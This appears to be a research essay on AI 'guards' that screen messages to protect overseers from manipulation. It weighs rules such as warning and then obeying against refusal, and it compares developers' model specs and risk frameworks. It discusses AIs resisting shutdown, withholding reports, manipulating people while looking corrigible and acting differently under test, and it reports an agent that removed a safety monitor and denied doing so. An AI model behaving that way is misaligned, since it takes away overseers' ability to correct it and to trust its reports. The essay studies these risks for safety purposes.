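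Even a guard that detects manipulation well may refuse mostly legitimate orders if manipulation is rare. In a hypothetical example, 10 out of 1,000 orders to switch off a guard result from manipulation. The guard recognises 9 of these but also wrongly suspects about 50 (5%) of the other 990. If it refuses every order it suspects, about 85% of the orders it refuses will be legitimate.

Refusing could still be worthwhile if a successful attack did far more damage than several wrongful refusals. But suppose 10 of the legitimate orders come from overseers trying to correct a serious fault they have noticed in the guard, and this fault makes it refuse all 10. The guard then stops 9 attacks but also blocks 10 necessary corrections.

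A guard may also have information that its overseer lacks, such as messages it has withheld. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a study by Garber and colleagues showing that even aligned agents can resist shutdown when they have private information. Carey and Everitt report that some AI systems designed to learn people's goals from their behaviour may ignore instructions from people who are not fully rational. A guard that thinks its overseer is under someone's influence has an obvious reason to ignore the overseer's instructions too.

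There are at least four rules a guard could follow when it suspects that an order to switch it off resulted from manipulation.

| Rule | If an attacker has manipulated the overseer | If the guard is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the overseer, then obey | The defence ends unless the warning works | The overseer can switch it off at once |
| Wait a day and ask again | The overseer has time to reconsider | It stays on for a day and can argue its case |
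| Ask a second person | The attacker has to persuade both people | It can influence what the second person hears |
| Refuse | The defence holds | The overseer can't correct it |

These rules can be combined. Max Harms, who has argued that corrigibility should be an AI system's only goal, wrote short stories about how such a system would behave. In one story, the system answers to two people, and one of them orders it to shut down so that he can alter it by himself. The system shouts a warning to the other person, asks the first whether he is sure, and then shuts down, leaving the two people to resolve the conflict without it.

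This seems better than outright refusal because it works reasonably well even if the guard has misjudged the situation. A correct warning gives the second person a chance to intervene, and a false alarm takes up some of their time. It works best if the second person doesn't normally get their information through the same guard.

A waiting period is harder to apply here. Delay suits approvals but not orders to stop, and an order to switch off a guard is both, because it stops an AI system and approves the removal of a safeguard.

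The institution could treat these two effects separately. An order to switch off the guard would take effect immediately, but it would also suspend all high-stakes approvals until a second person confirmed the order or another guard was running. An attacker who talked the overseer into switching off the guard would gain a pause instead of an approval. If the system under review was already running, it would have to pause too. The main drawback is disruption, which an attacker might exploit, for example to delay an urgent security fix.

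If the overseer asks the guard to do something harmful, such as send a model's weights to a stranger, the guard can refuse and still let people switch it off. Resisting being switched off is harder to defend, because it takes away people's main remedy if the guard's judgment is bad.

### Views that never change

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, has described how protection from persuasion could preserve people's mistakes for a very long time. He assumes that several other things go well: AI systems do what people want, power stays fairly evenly distributed, nobody needs a job to live comfortably, and governments neither force AI systems to expose people to diverse views nor let people isolate themselves completely.

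In this world, AI makes outside influences much more dangerous by making it easy to study anyone and work out how to manipulate them. It also makes isolation much easier. Parents who want to protect their children's faith can have an AI write ten thousand good novels that share their values, teach advanced mathematics without mentioning evolution, and watch everything the children read. A pastor asks an AI how contact with AI will affect the congregation, and it recommends filters, lessons and monitoring. If medicine also lets people live indefinitely, the same church elders could still be in charge in the year 3000.

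Some of Shlegeris's friends expect people to give up false beliefs, given enough time to reflect. Shlegeris thinks these friends wrongly assume that everyone values the truth as much as they do. Many people would hold on to a belief central to their identity rather than accept that they should believe what a wiser version of themselves would. If an AI told them their faith was unfounded, they would switch to an AI that agreed with them.

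Overseers have more reason than most people to look for their own mistakes, but they could still end up in a similar position by accident. Suppose an AI company's safety team sets up a guard while everyone thinks the company's monitoring is sound. The guard learns from the team what a bad argument looks like, and later treats criticism of the monitoring as an attempt to mislead the team. New staff might normally bring new doubts, but they get the same guard. One remedy would be for the guard's settings to expire every year. People who hadn't chosen the settings could then read a sample of what the guard had withheld before deciding whether to renew them.

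Dai has proposed a more ambitious solution, which he calls "metaphilosophical paternalism". AI systems would use a true theory of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning good to support people's philosophical reasoning, correct their errors and help them resist manipulation. Since no such theory exists yet, he also favours pausing AI development, presumably for decades, while researchers look for one. He hoped that most people would eventually accept the theory, so that nobody would have to impose it.

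One commenter doubted this, because many people would judge the theory by whether it contradicted beliefs they already held. Changing their minds might then require persuasion that would work just as well for false beliefs. Another commenter suspected there might be no good theory to find. Dai thought both outcomes were possible, but suggested that people might accept the theory before anyone had worked out which of their beliefs it contradicted.

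This proposal also relies heavily on one theory. If the theory contained a mistake, AI systems that corrected everyone's reasoning would spread it to the people who might otherwise have noticed it. Dai was already worried about filters that steer moral progress in the 2021 debate, and a filter built on an official theory of good reasoning would be even harder to challenge.

### Telling protection from control

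Good results aren't enough to show that a guard is protecting people without controlling them. Carey and Everitt describe an AI that manipulates a person into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite. The AI still shuts down whenever it should, because it has worked out what the person values. Someone who looked only at the results would find nothing wrong, even though the person's instructions had become meaningless.

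Another possible test compares people's values with what they would have been if the AI had never existed. Harms used a similar comparison in an attempt to define corrigibility mathematically, and described that part as half-baked. The test is particularly unhelpful for judging a guard. Without the guard, an attacker might have manipulated the overseer, so a guard that did its job perfectly could cause a large change in the overseer's values.

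Abram Demski (2025), in *Legitimate Deliberation*, suggests judging the reasoning itself. He starts with *endorsement*. Alice endorses Bob's opinion on a question if, on learning how likely Bob thinks something is, she would expect to adopt the same probability. For a claim X, that means

P<sub>Alice</sub>(X | P<sub>Bob</sub>(X) = p) = p.

Alice might endorse Bob's opinions on car repairs but not on politics. She also might not endorse her own future opinions if she expects to be drunk when she forms them.

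People can endorse the wrong things, so an AI that only maximised endorsement would probably exploit their mistakes. Demski therefore uses *legitimacy* for the ideal that endorsement aims at, which is reasoning that people ought to trust.

An AI that fully endorses whatever beliefs its developers will later train into it would shut down today if it predicted that tomorrow they would say it should have. This seems corrigible, but if the AI can manipulate the developers into approving of the manipulation, it will endorse that approval too. To prevent this, Demski proposes that the AI discount feedback in proportion to how illegitimate it seems. It would then gain nothing from manipulating its developers, because it wouldn't believe the resulting feedback.

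This gives a guard a principled reason to distrust an order that an attacker has planted, but it doesn't solve the problem of the three-hour conversation. Demski says his AI wouldn't resist shutdown "unless there are real signs of illegitimacy", and a paranoid guard would believe it had seen such signs.

Demski also lists dozens of features that can make reasoning legitimate. He suspects that no simple theory covers them all, and warns that a system could still cause a catastrophe if it recognised most forms of manipulation but missed a few. One commenter added that people's ideas about legitimacy conflict, so different ways of reconciling them could lead to very different conclusions.

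The list is more promising as a set of questions for people outside the guard. Several of its features are things that an auditor could check:

- Did someone choose the argument to reach a particular conclusion?
- Is there an equally good argument for the opposite conclusion?
- Have people with relevant knowledge had a chance to object?
- Has the argument survived serious attempts to disprove it?

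An auditor can ask these questions about the guard's warnings as well as the attacker's messages. A guard that withholds a report and leaves no record does badly on the third question, because nobody can object to a decision they don't know about. The questions give auditors a reason to be suspicious of any guard that makes itself harder to challenge, though they don't draw a precise line between protection and control.

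### What each design gives up

Letting a guard advise people but never block anything would limit its power. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) similarly proposes treating AI assistants in general, or the companies behind them, as fiduciaries, meaning advisers with a duty to put their clients' interests first. A fiduciary offers guidance but isn't a moral authority, and it respects the user's autonomy. The wardens in the trials could only advise, and they still turned some people against good advice. The main drawback of an advice-only guard is that manipulative messages still reach the overseer.

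An advisory guard can also gain influence by giving its view first. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 people to consider four products on Amazon. After reading a description, participants saw an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in either order. Whichever they saw first anchored their judgment, and only the reviews could shift that judgment when shown second. Participants said they preferred the reviews, but often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) similarly found that summaries changed attitudes on public issues more when placed at the top of the page than in the middle.

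These results suggest that an overseer should read important reports before seeing the guard's comments. But if a report is manipulative, that order lets the attacker influence the overseer before the guard can. An institution could have one person start with the report and another with the guard's assessment.

A guard that blocks messages can at least list what it has withheld and why. In the example of the ten reports, an overseer who learned that the guard had withheld three warnings and no reassurances would have good reason to investigate. *The Privacy Guardian Agent* (2026), which considers an AI that handles privacy choices for its user, recommends that users review high-stakes decisions and be able to audit past ones. It also warns that such an agent could become a source of manipulation if vendors' interests came to shape its behaviour.

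Making a guard's slant visible may not be enough to protect an overseer. The originals may be dangerous to read, so it may be safer for someone with no part in the decision to check a sample. An overseer could also know that a guard's summaries were slanted and keep using them because they were quick and well written. People made a similar choice in a study by Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, in which 2,939 people wrote about politics with and without AI help. The help changed how readers saw the writers, for example by making them seem more opinionated. The writers objected to many of these changes but still preferred the AI-assisted text, even when they knew about the changes.

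Competing guards from different developers could catch each other's mistakes. Suppose each guard catches 90% of manipulative messages and wrongly blocks 5% of honest ones, and that their errors are independent. If a message is withheld only when both guards flag it, the share of honest messages blocked falls from 5% to 0.25%, but the share of manipulative messages that get through rises from 10% to 19%. Guards trained on similar data will tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit.

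Competition may not favour the most accurate guard either. In one speculative story set in 2028, people choose AI advisers that suit their politics, and one adviser becomes especially good at making its users distrust a more accurate rival. Overseers might likewise choose whichever guard agrees with them, so it would be safer for someone else to choose.

Finally, a human should be able to switch the guard off, preferably someone who doesn't depend on it for information. A guard that screens everything this person reads can hide evidence of its own faults, but without that screening the person has no protection from other persuaders. The institution can reduce the risk from those persuaders by giving this person no power to approve anything. An attacker who won them over could then get the guard switched off, but doing so would also stop high-stakes approvals.

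## What developers' published rules ask of their models

Most overseers will use a general-purpose assistant rather than build their own guard against manipulation. The assistant's response to a manipulator will depend largely on how its developer trained it. Several developers publish the rules they train their models to follow. If overseers need defence against manipulation, those rules should include it.

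Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and priorities the company wants its Claude models to have, and leaves a lot to the model's judgment. OpenAI's Model Spec is closer to a rulebook. Each principle has a level of authority, from "root", which nobody can override in a conversation, down to defaults that developers or users can change. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

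The third document, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, is a draft released in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft is 37 pages long and will guide model development from 2027. The table compares the two documents that already guide training.

| Question | Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) | OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2026) |
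|---|---|---|
| Does it forbid the model to manipulate its own users and overseers? | Yes | Largely. OpenAI rules out using its models for "manipulation", and a model may not hide or falsify information its overseers need |
| Must the model protect them from manipulation by others? | No general duty, but it should help people be "smarter and saner" and report other AI systems that go rogue | No general duty, but it should strengthen people's ability to decide for themselves and flag compromised oversight |
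| What if an instruction seems to result from manipulation? | No rule for a legitimate overseer who has been manipulated. If the wrong people control the model, it should become "safely passive and non-participatory" | No specific rule. The model can object, but a legitimate decision stands |
| Does it limit protection against the person's wishes? | Yes. Claude should respect choices it would not make, and should not resist shutdown | Yes. The model should help people reflect, but not decide for them |

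### Protecting the model and protecting the person

Both documents set strict rules for the model's own conduct. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude not to deceive or manipulate the people it takes instructions from, and companies that build products on Claude can't order it to manipulate their customers against the customers' interests. As a rough test, if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is trying to influence them, something has probably gone wrong. The test would catch an AI with a hidden aim, but not the honest but mistaken AI that Dai described.

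OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes a ban on manipulation among its "red lines". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the red lines unchanged in the new version. In the 2025 text, they appear in an overview written mainly for human readers, and they are more promises about what OpenAI will allow than instructions to the model.

Both companies' rules also address attempts to manipulate the *model*. Under the 2025 Model Spec, web pages, quoted text and the output of other programs have no authority, so a model should ignore a command hidden in a website unless someone with authority has told it otherwise. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 version lists "third-party manipulation" among three main sources of risk. Since the earlier version's example was a malicious command on a website, the new phrase probably also refers to attacks on the model. Anthropic's constitution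 similarly tells Claude to stand firm against seemingly compelling arguments for crossing one of its absolute limits.

The rules protect the person using the model less explicitly. For example, a safety officer might ask an assistant to summarise a developer's report that contains a hidden command to the assistant and a carefully one-sided case for releasing a model. The rules clearly tell the assistant to ignore the command. A good assistant might also warn the officer about the one-sided case, but the rules don't clearly tell it to.

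The constitution's nearest rule to such a duty is that Claude should report rogue behaviour by other AIs to the humans responsible, even if nobody has asked. An AI that was secretly deceiving its overseers would presumably count as rogue, but a lobbyist's chatbot that did exactly what the lobbyist wanted would not. More generally, the constitution separates Claude's responsibility for harm it causes from any role in preventing harm that nobody has asked it to address, and it puts many limits on that preventive role. The 2015 corrigibility conditions set much the same boundary, since they covered only manipulation by the agent itself.

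OpenAI draws a similar boundary for a different reason. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it explains that benefiting humanity is its own goal and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If models decided which instructions to obey based on what was good for society, OpenAI would in effect be ruling on moral questions for everyone. A model that tried to protect the public from persuasion on its own initiative would be doing what OpenAI has ruled out. Protecting the user who instructs it is easier to justify, because the user can decline the protection.

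The persuader may be the developer itself. Anthropic has more to gain than almost anyone from persuading a regulator that Claude is safe, and the regulator's staff may well use Claude. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* quotes Shany's complaint that the constitution avoids addressing possible conflicts between Claude's loyalty to Anthropic and its commitment to an "epistemic ecosystem of trust". The constitution does tell Claude not to favour Anthropic's interests when it informs or advises people. That helps, but a regulator would be unwise to rely on a rule that the regulated company wrote and trained into the model.

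### When an order looks planted

Neither document has a specific rule for orders that someone has manipulated a legitimate overseer into giving. The constitution's closest provision covers cases such as thieves stealing the model or someone at Anthropic training it without authorisation. Claude should then stop helping, but it still shouldn't lie, sabotage anything or resist shutdown. The provision doesn't obviously apply to an overseer whom a rival's AI has misled, because that overseer, unlike the people in those cases, still has the right to give orders.

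OpenAI added a root-level principle on oversight in October 2026. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news article in 日本時事新聞 that compares the new text with August's, reports that the model must remain corrigible. It must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop it, and must not obstruct them directly or indirectly. It should accept that its judgment can be wrong even when it is confident, and doesn't outrank a legitimate decision by the people responsible. If it disagrees, or notices signs of dangerous or hidden behaviour, it should say so through proper channels where they exist. Mowshowitz's summary of this duty includes reporting evidence of "compromised oversight".

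This is closest to the rule that a guard that suspects manipulation should warn the overseer and then obey. Whether a model would give the warning depends on what counts as compromised. A stolen password clearly counts, and an overseer who has spent three hours talking to a persuasive AI might, but a model could reasonably conclude that the overseer had changed their mind without being compromised.

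In the Model Spec's most useful example for this problem, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait a little before deciding. It would be wrong to order the cake without comment, which ignores the earlier request, or to refuse flatly, which gives that request too much weight.

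An overseer is in nearly the same position if they order a guard to switch off after telling it last month to stay on no matter what. In the 2025 text, a later instruction replaces a conflicting earlier one from the same person, though in the dessert example the earlier instruction is still a reason to ask. Like a waiting period, the question protects people mainly from impulses. Someone craving cake may reconsider when asked, but a well-prepared manipulator will have told the overseer to expect the question and how to answer it.

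The new Spec also limits how far a model may rely on what people would want after reflection. A model can point out overlooked consequences, or suggest that a user might later regret sending an angry email. It should not treat its forecast of the user's eventual decision as one "the user has already made" (quoted by Mowshowitz). In Christiano's model of distorted judgment, the assistant acts on its best estimate of what idealised deliberation would conclude. OpenAI's rule lets the assistant make that estimate but not act on it in the user's place. This protects people from a paternalistic assistant, but it also lets a manipulated user's decision stand.

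The root-level ban on hiding relevant information creates another difficulty for a model acting as a guard. Suppose a safety team uses an OpenAI model to screen its messages, and the model withholds a report it classifies as manipulative. If the report also contains real evidence of danger, the model may have broken the rule. The safest way to comply would be to pass everything on with a warning, or to list what it has withheld and let the team ask for it. This seems sensible, although it rules out the strongest kinds of filtering.

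Both companies treat doing nothing as the safe fallback. A compromised Claude should become passive, and the 2025 Model Spec tells a model to default to inaction when two root principles conflict. This makes sense for an agent that might delete files or move money. But a model that is supposed to protect an overseer from persuasion leaves that person unprotected when it becomes passive, so an institution can't rely on the fallback to keep people safe unless high-stakes approvals stop at the same time.

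*Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes Microsoft's draft as setting behavioural boundaries for the company's in-house models. The draft is especially firm on obedience. THE Journal reported in September 2026 that it ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. These priorities determine what a model does when its overseer orders it to stop, but not whether it must warn the overseer about whoever prompted the order. Microsoft could still add such a requirement before the final version.

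Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Model Spec is that many of its examples have obvious answers and teach little about hard cases. A manipulated overseer would be a good hard case to add. OpenAI would have to say which matters most when an overseer has been misled: their present order, their earlier one, or the facts they are missing.

### What company risk frameworks measure

Developers also publish frameworks for deciding when a model has become dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the framework's threshold for this risk if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm likely to result. In November 2025 the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold.

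That result is mildly reassuring about the public. Persuading one regulator could do more harm than persuading a thousand members of the public, but the experiments with Gemini 3 Pro did not study overseers, so the result is less informative about them.

OpenAI has gone in the other direction. Its original Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and autonomy. The highest of its four risk levels for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own natural interest. OpenAI was therefore at one time formally watching for something very close to the extreme form of premise 2, the power to persuade anyone of anything. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o at the second-lowest level for persuasion.

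OpenAI dropped the persuasion category when it revised the framework in April 2025. It now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion didn't meet these criteria and said it would instead handle the risk through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse such as influence operations.

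These reasons are fairly good for mass persuasion. If a chatbot shifts voters' opinions by a few points, the effect is hard to measure outside an experiment, and opponents have time to respond. The same reasons are much weaker for persuasion aimed at overseers. If an AI talks a safety team into publishing a model's weights, nobody can get the weights back, and the harm could be as severe as anything the framework still tracks. OpenAI seems to have assessed persuasion as a single risk, even though the case for tracking it depends on who is being persuaded.

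Later in 2025 OpenAI signed the EU code of practice, which requires companies to assess harmful manipulation, so it has not dropped the subject entirely. But gaps in the Model Spec matter more now that OpenAI relies on it for some of the protection a risk threshold used to provide. The Spec mostly governs what OpenAI's own models say, so it can't restrain a persuasive model built by another company.

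Neither framework's threshold measures how well a model can guard people against manipulation. A manipulation test measures how far a model can move someone towards a chosen conclusion. A model that scores low could still be a useless guard, because it misses one-sided arguments or explains them poorly. A model that scores very high might be an excellent guard or a dangerous one. Low manipulation scores are therefore evidence about premise 2 but not about premise 5.

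### Two ways to read the silence

One reading is that the developers left out an explicit duty because their general principles already imply it. Neither company's model needs a special rule, for example, to tell a pensioner that an email from the bank looks like a scam. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the Model Spec's value of human agency as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves", which a manipulator weakens. OpenAI also says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Anthropic's constitution relies on judgment even more.

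This is the same inference that led from Christiano's list to a duty of defence, and it is probably correct for everyday cases. An assistant that noticed the scam but summarised the email without mentioning it would be unhelpful by any normal standard.

The inference is weaker for oversight, partly because the rules have different levels of authority. Newsroom America describes the new guidance on human agency as defaults, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change. A duty that follows from a default is no harder to switch off than the default. If a manipulator has already convinced an overseer that the assistant's warnings are a nuisance, the overseer can tell the assistant to stop giving them. Supporting oversight is a root-level principle, so a duty to defend overseers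 from manipulation would be much more secure if OpenAI stated that it was part of that principle.

Other rules also discourage unrequested warnings. The Model Spec tells models not to turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture. A model could break this rule by adding an essay on the writer's motives when an overseer asked for a two-line summary of a report. But models may already say too little. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*, which proposes text for developers to add to their rules, found that frontier models raised relevant considerations less often than its author wanted. The proposed text calls the AI an adviser, "not a decision-maker", and the post warns that a model that raises too much could become annoying or seem to push an agenda.

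If the second reading is right and defence has been left out, the developers may have omitted it deliberately, and they have good reason to be wary of it. OpenAI and Anthropic both put great weight on models accepting correction, and a badly written duty to judge whether the corrector is thinking clearly could make a model too suspicious of the people correcting it.

The two companies could avoid most of that danger with a narrow rule. A model that sees evidence that someone is misleading the person it works for should tell that person what the evidence is, then follow their decision as it otherwise would. This rule would create a duty to inform without any new power to refuse, and it would be compatible with everything in the October 2026 principle on oversight. So although ordinary users may hardly notice the silence, it looks like a real gap in the rules for overseers, and one that is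 fairly easy to fill.

### What a test of defence would measure

A written duty would still be weak evidence of what models do. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. Constantin notes that, a week before the new version appeared, the company said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

The warden trial is a good starting point for a test because it counted false alarms as well as successful attacks. But its wardens were told to look for manipulation. A test of an ordinary assistant should give it some other job, such as summarising a report or keeping minutes, and record whether it warns the person unprompted. Otherwise the test would show only that the model can defend someone when asked, which isn't enough because an overseer who doesn't suspect anything won't ask.

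The test would also have to compare how often an assistant warns about manipulative messages with how often it warns about honest ones. In a hypothetical case, one report in ten is manipulative. One assistant warns about 60% of the manipulative reports and 50% of the honest ones, while a second warns about 40% of the manipulative reports and 4% of the honest ones. The first catches more attacks, so a test that counted only those would rank it higher. But a warning from the first raises the chance that a report is manipulative from 10% to only 12%, compared with 53% for the second, so overseers would soon learn to ignore the first assistant.

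Some of the honest messages should be alarming, such as a frightened engineer's plea to stop a release. The questions should have known answers. The participants should include people who review AI systems, and they should have enough time and evidence to check what they are told. The attacker should know about the assistant and have a chance to adapt to it.

After the warning, the tester could have the participant overrule the assistant or order it to switch off. A model that detects manipulation well but then argues, stalls or quietly withholds information would fail the corrigibility half of the test. Repeating the test with an assistant whose warnings are wrong would show whether people can still correct it.

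Developers would also need to know that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. The October 2026 Model Spec tells models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation, so that measurements taken in testing hold in normal use. This matters for persuasion tests because a model that recognised one could give careful warnings during the test and then go back to summarising without comment.

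Neither Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold nor OpenAI's current tracked categories require such a test, and no major developer appears to publish results from one routinely. Google DeepMind's debate training experiment is probably the closest a developer has come, but its judge was another AI, so it can't show whether a human overseer would have understood the critic's objections or acted on them.
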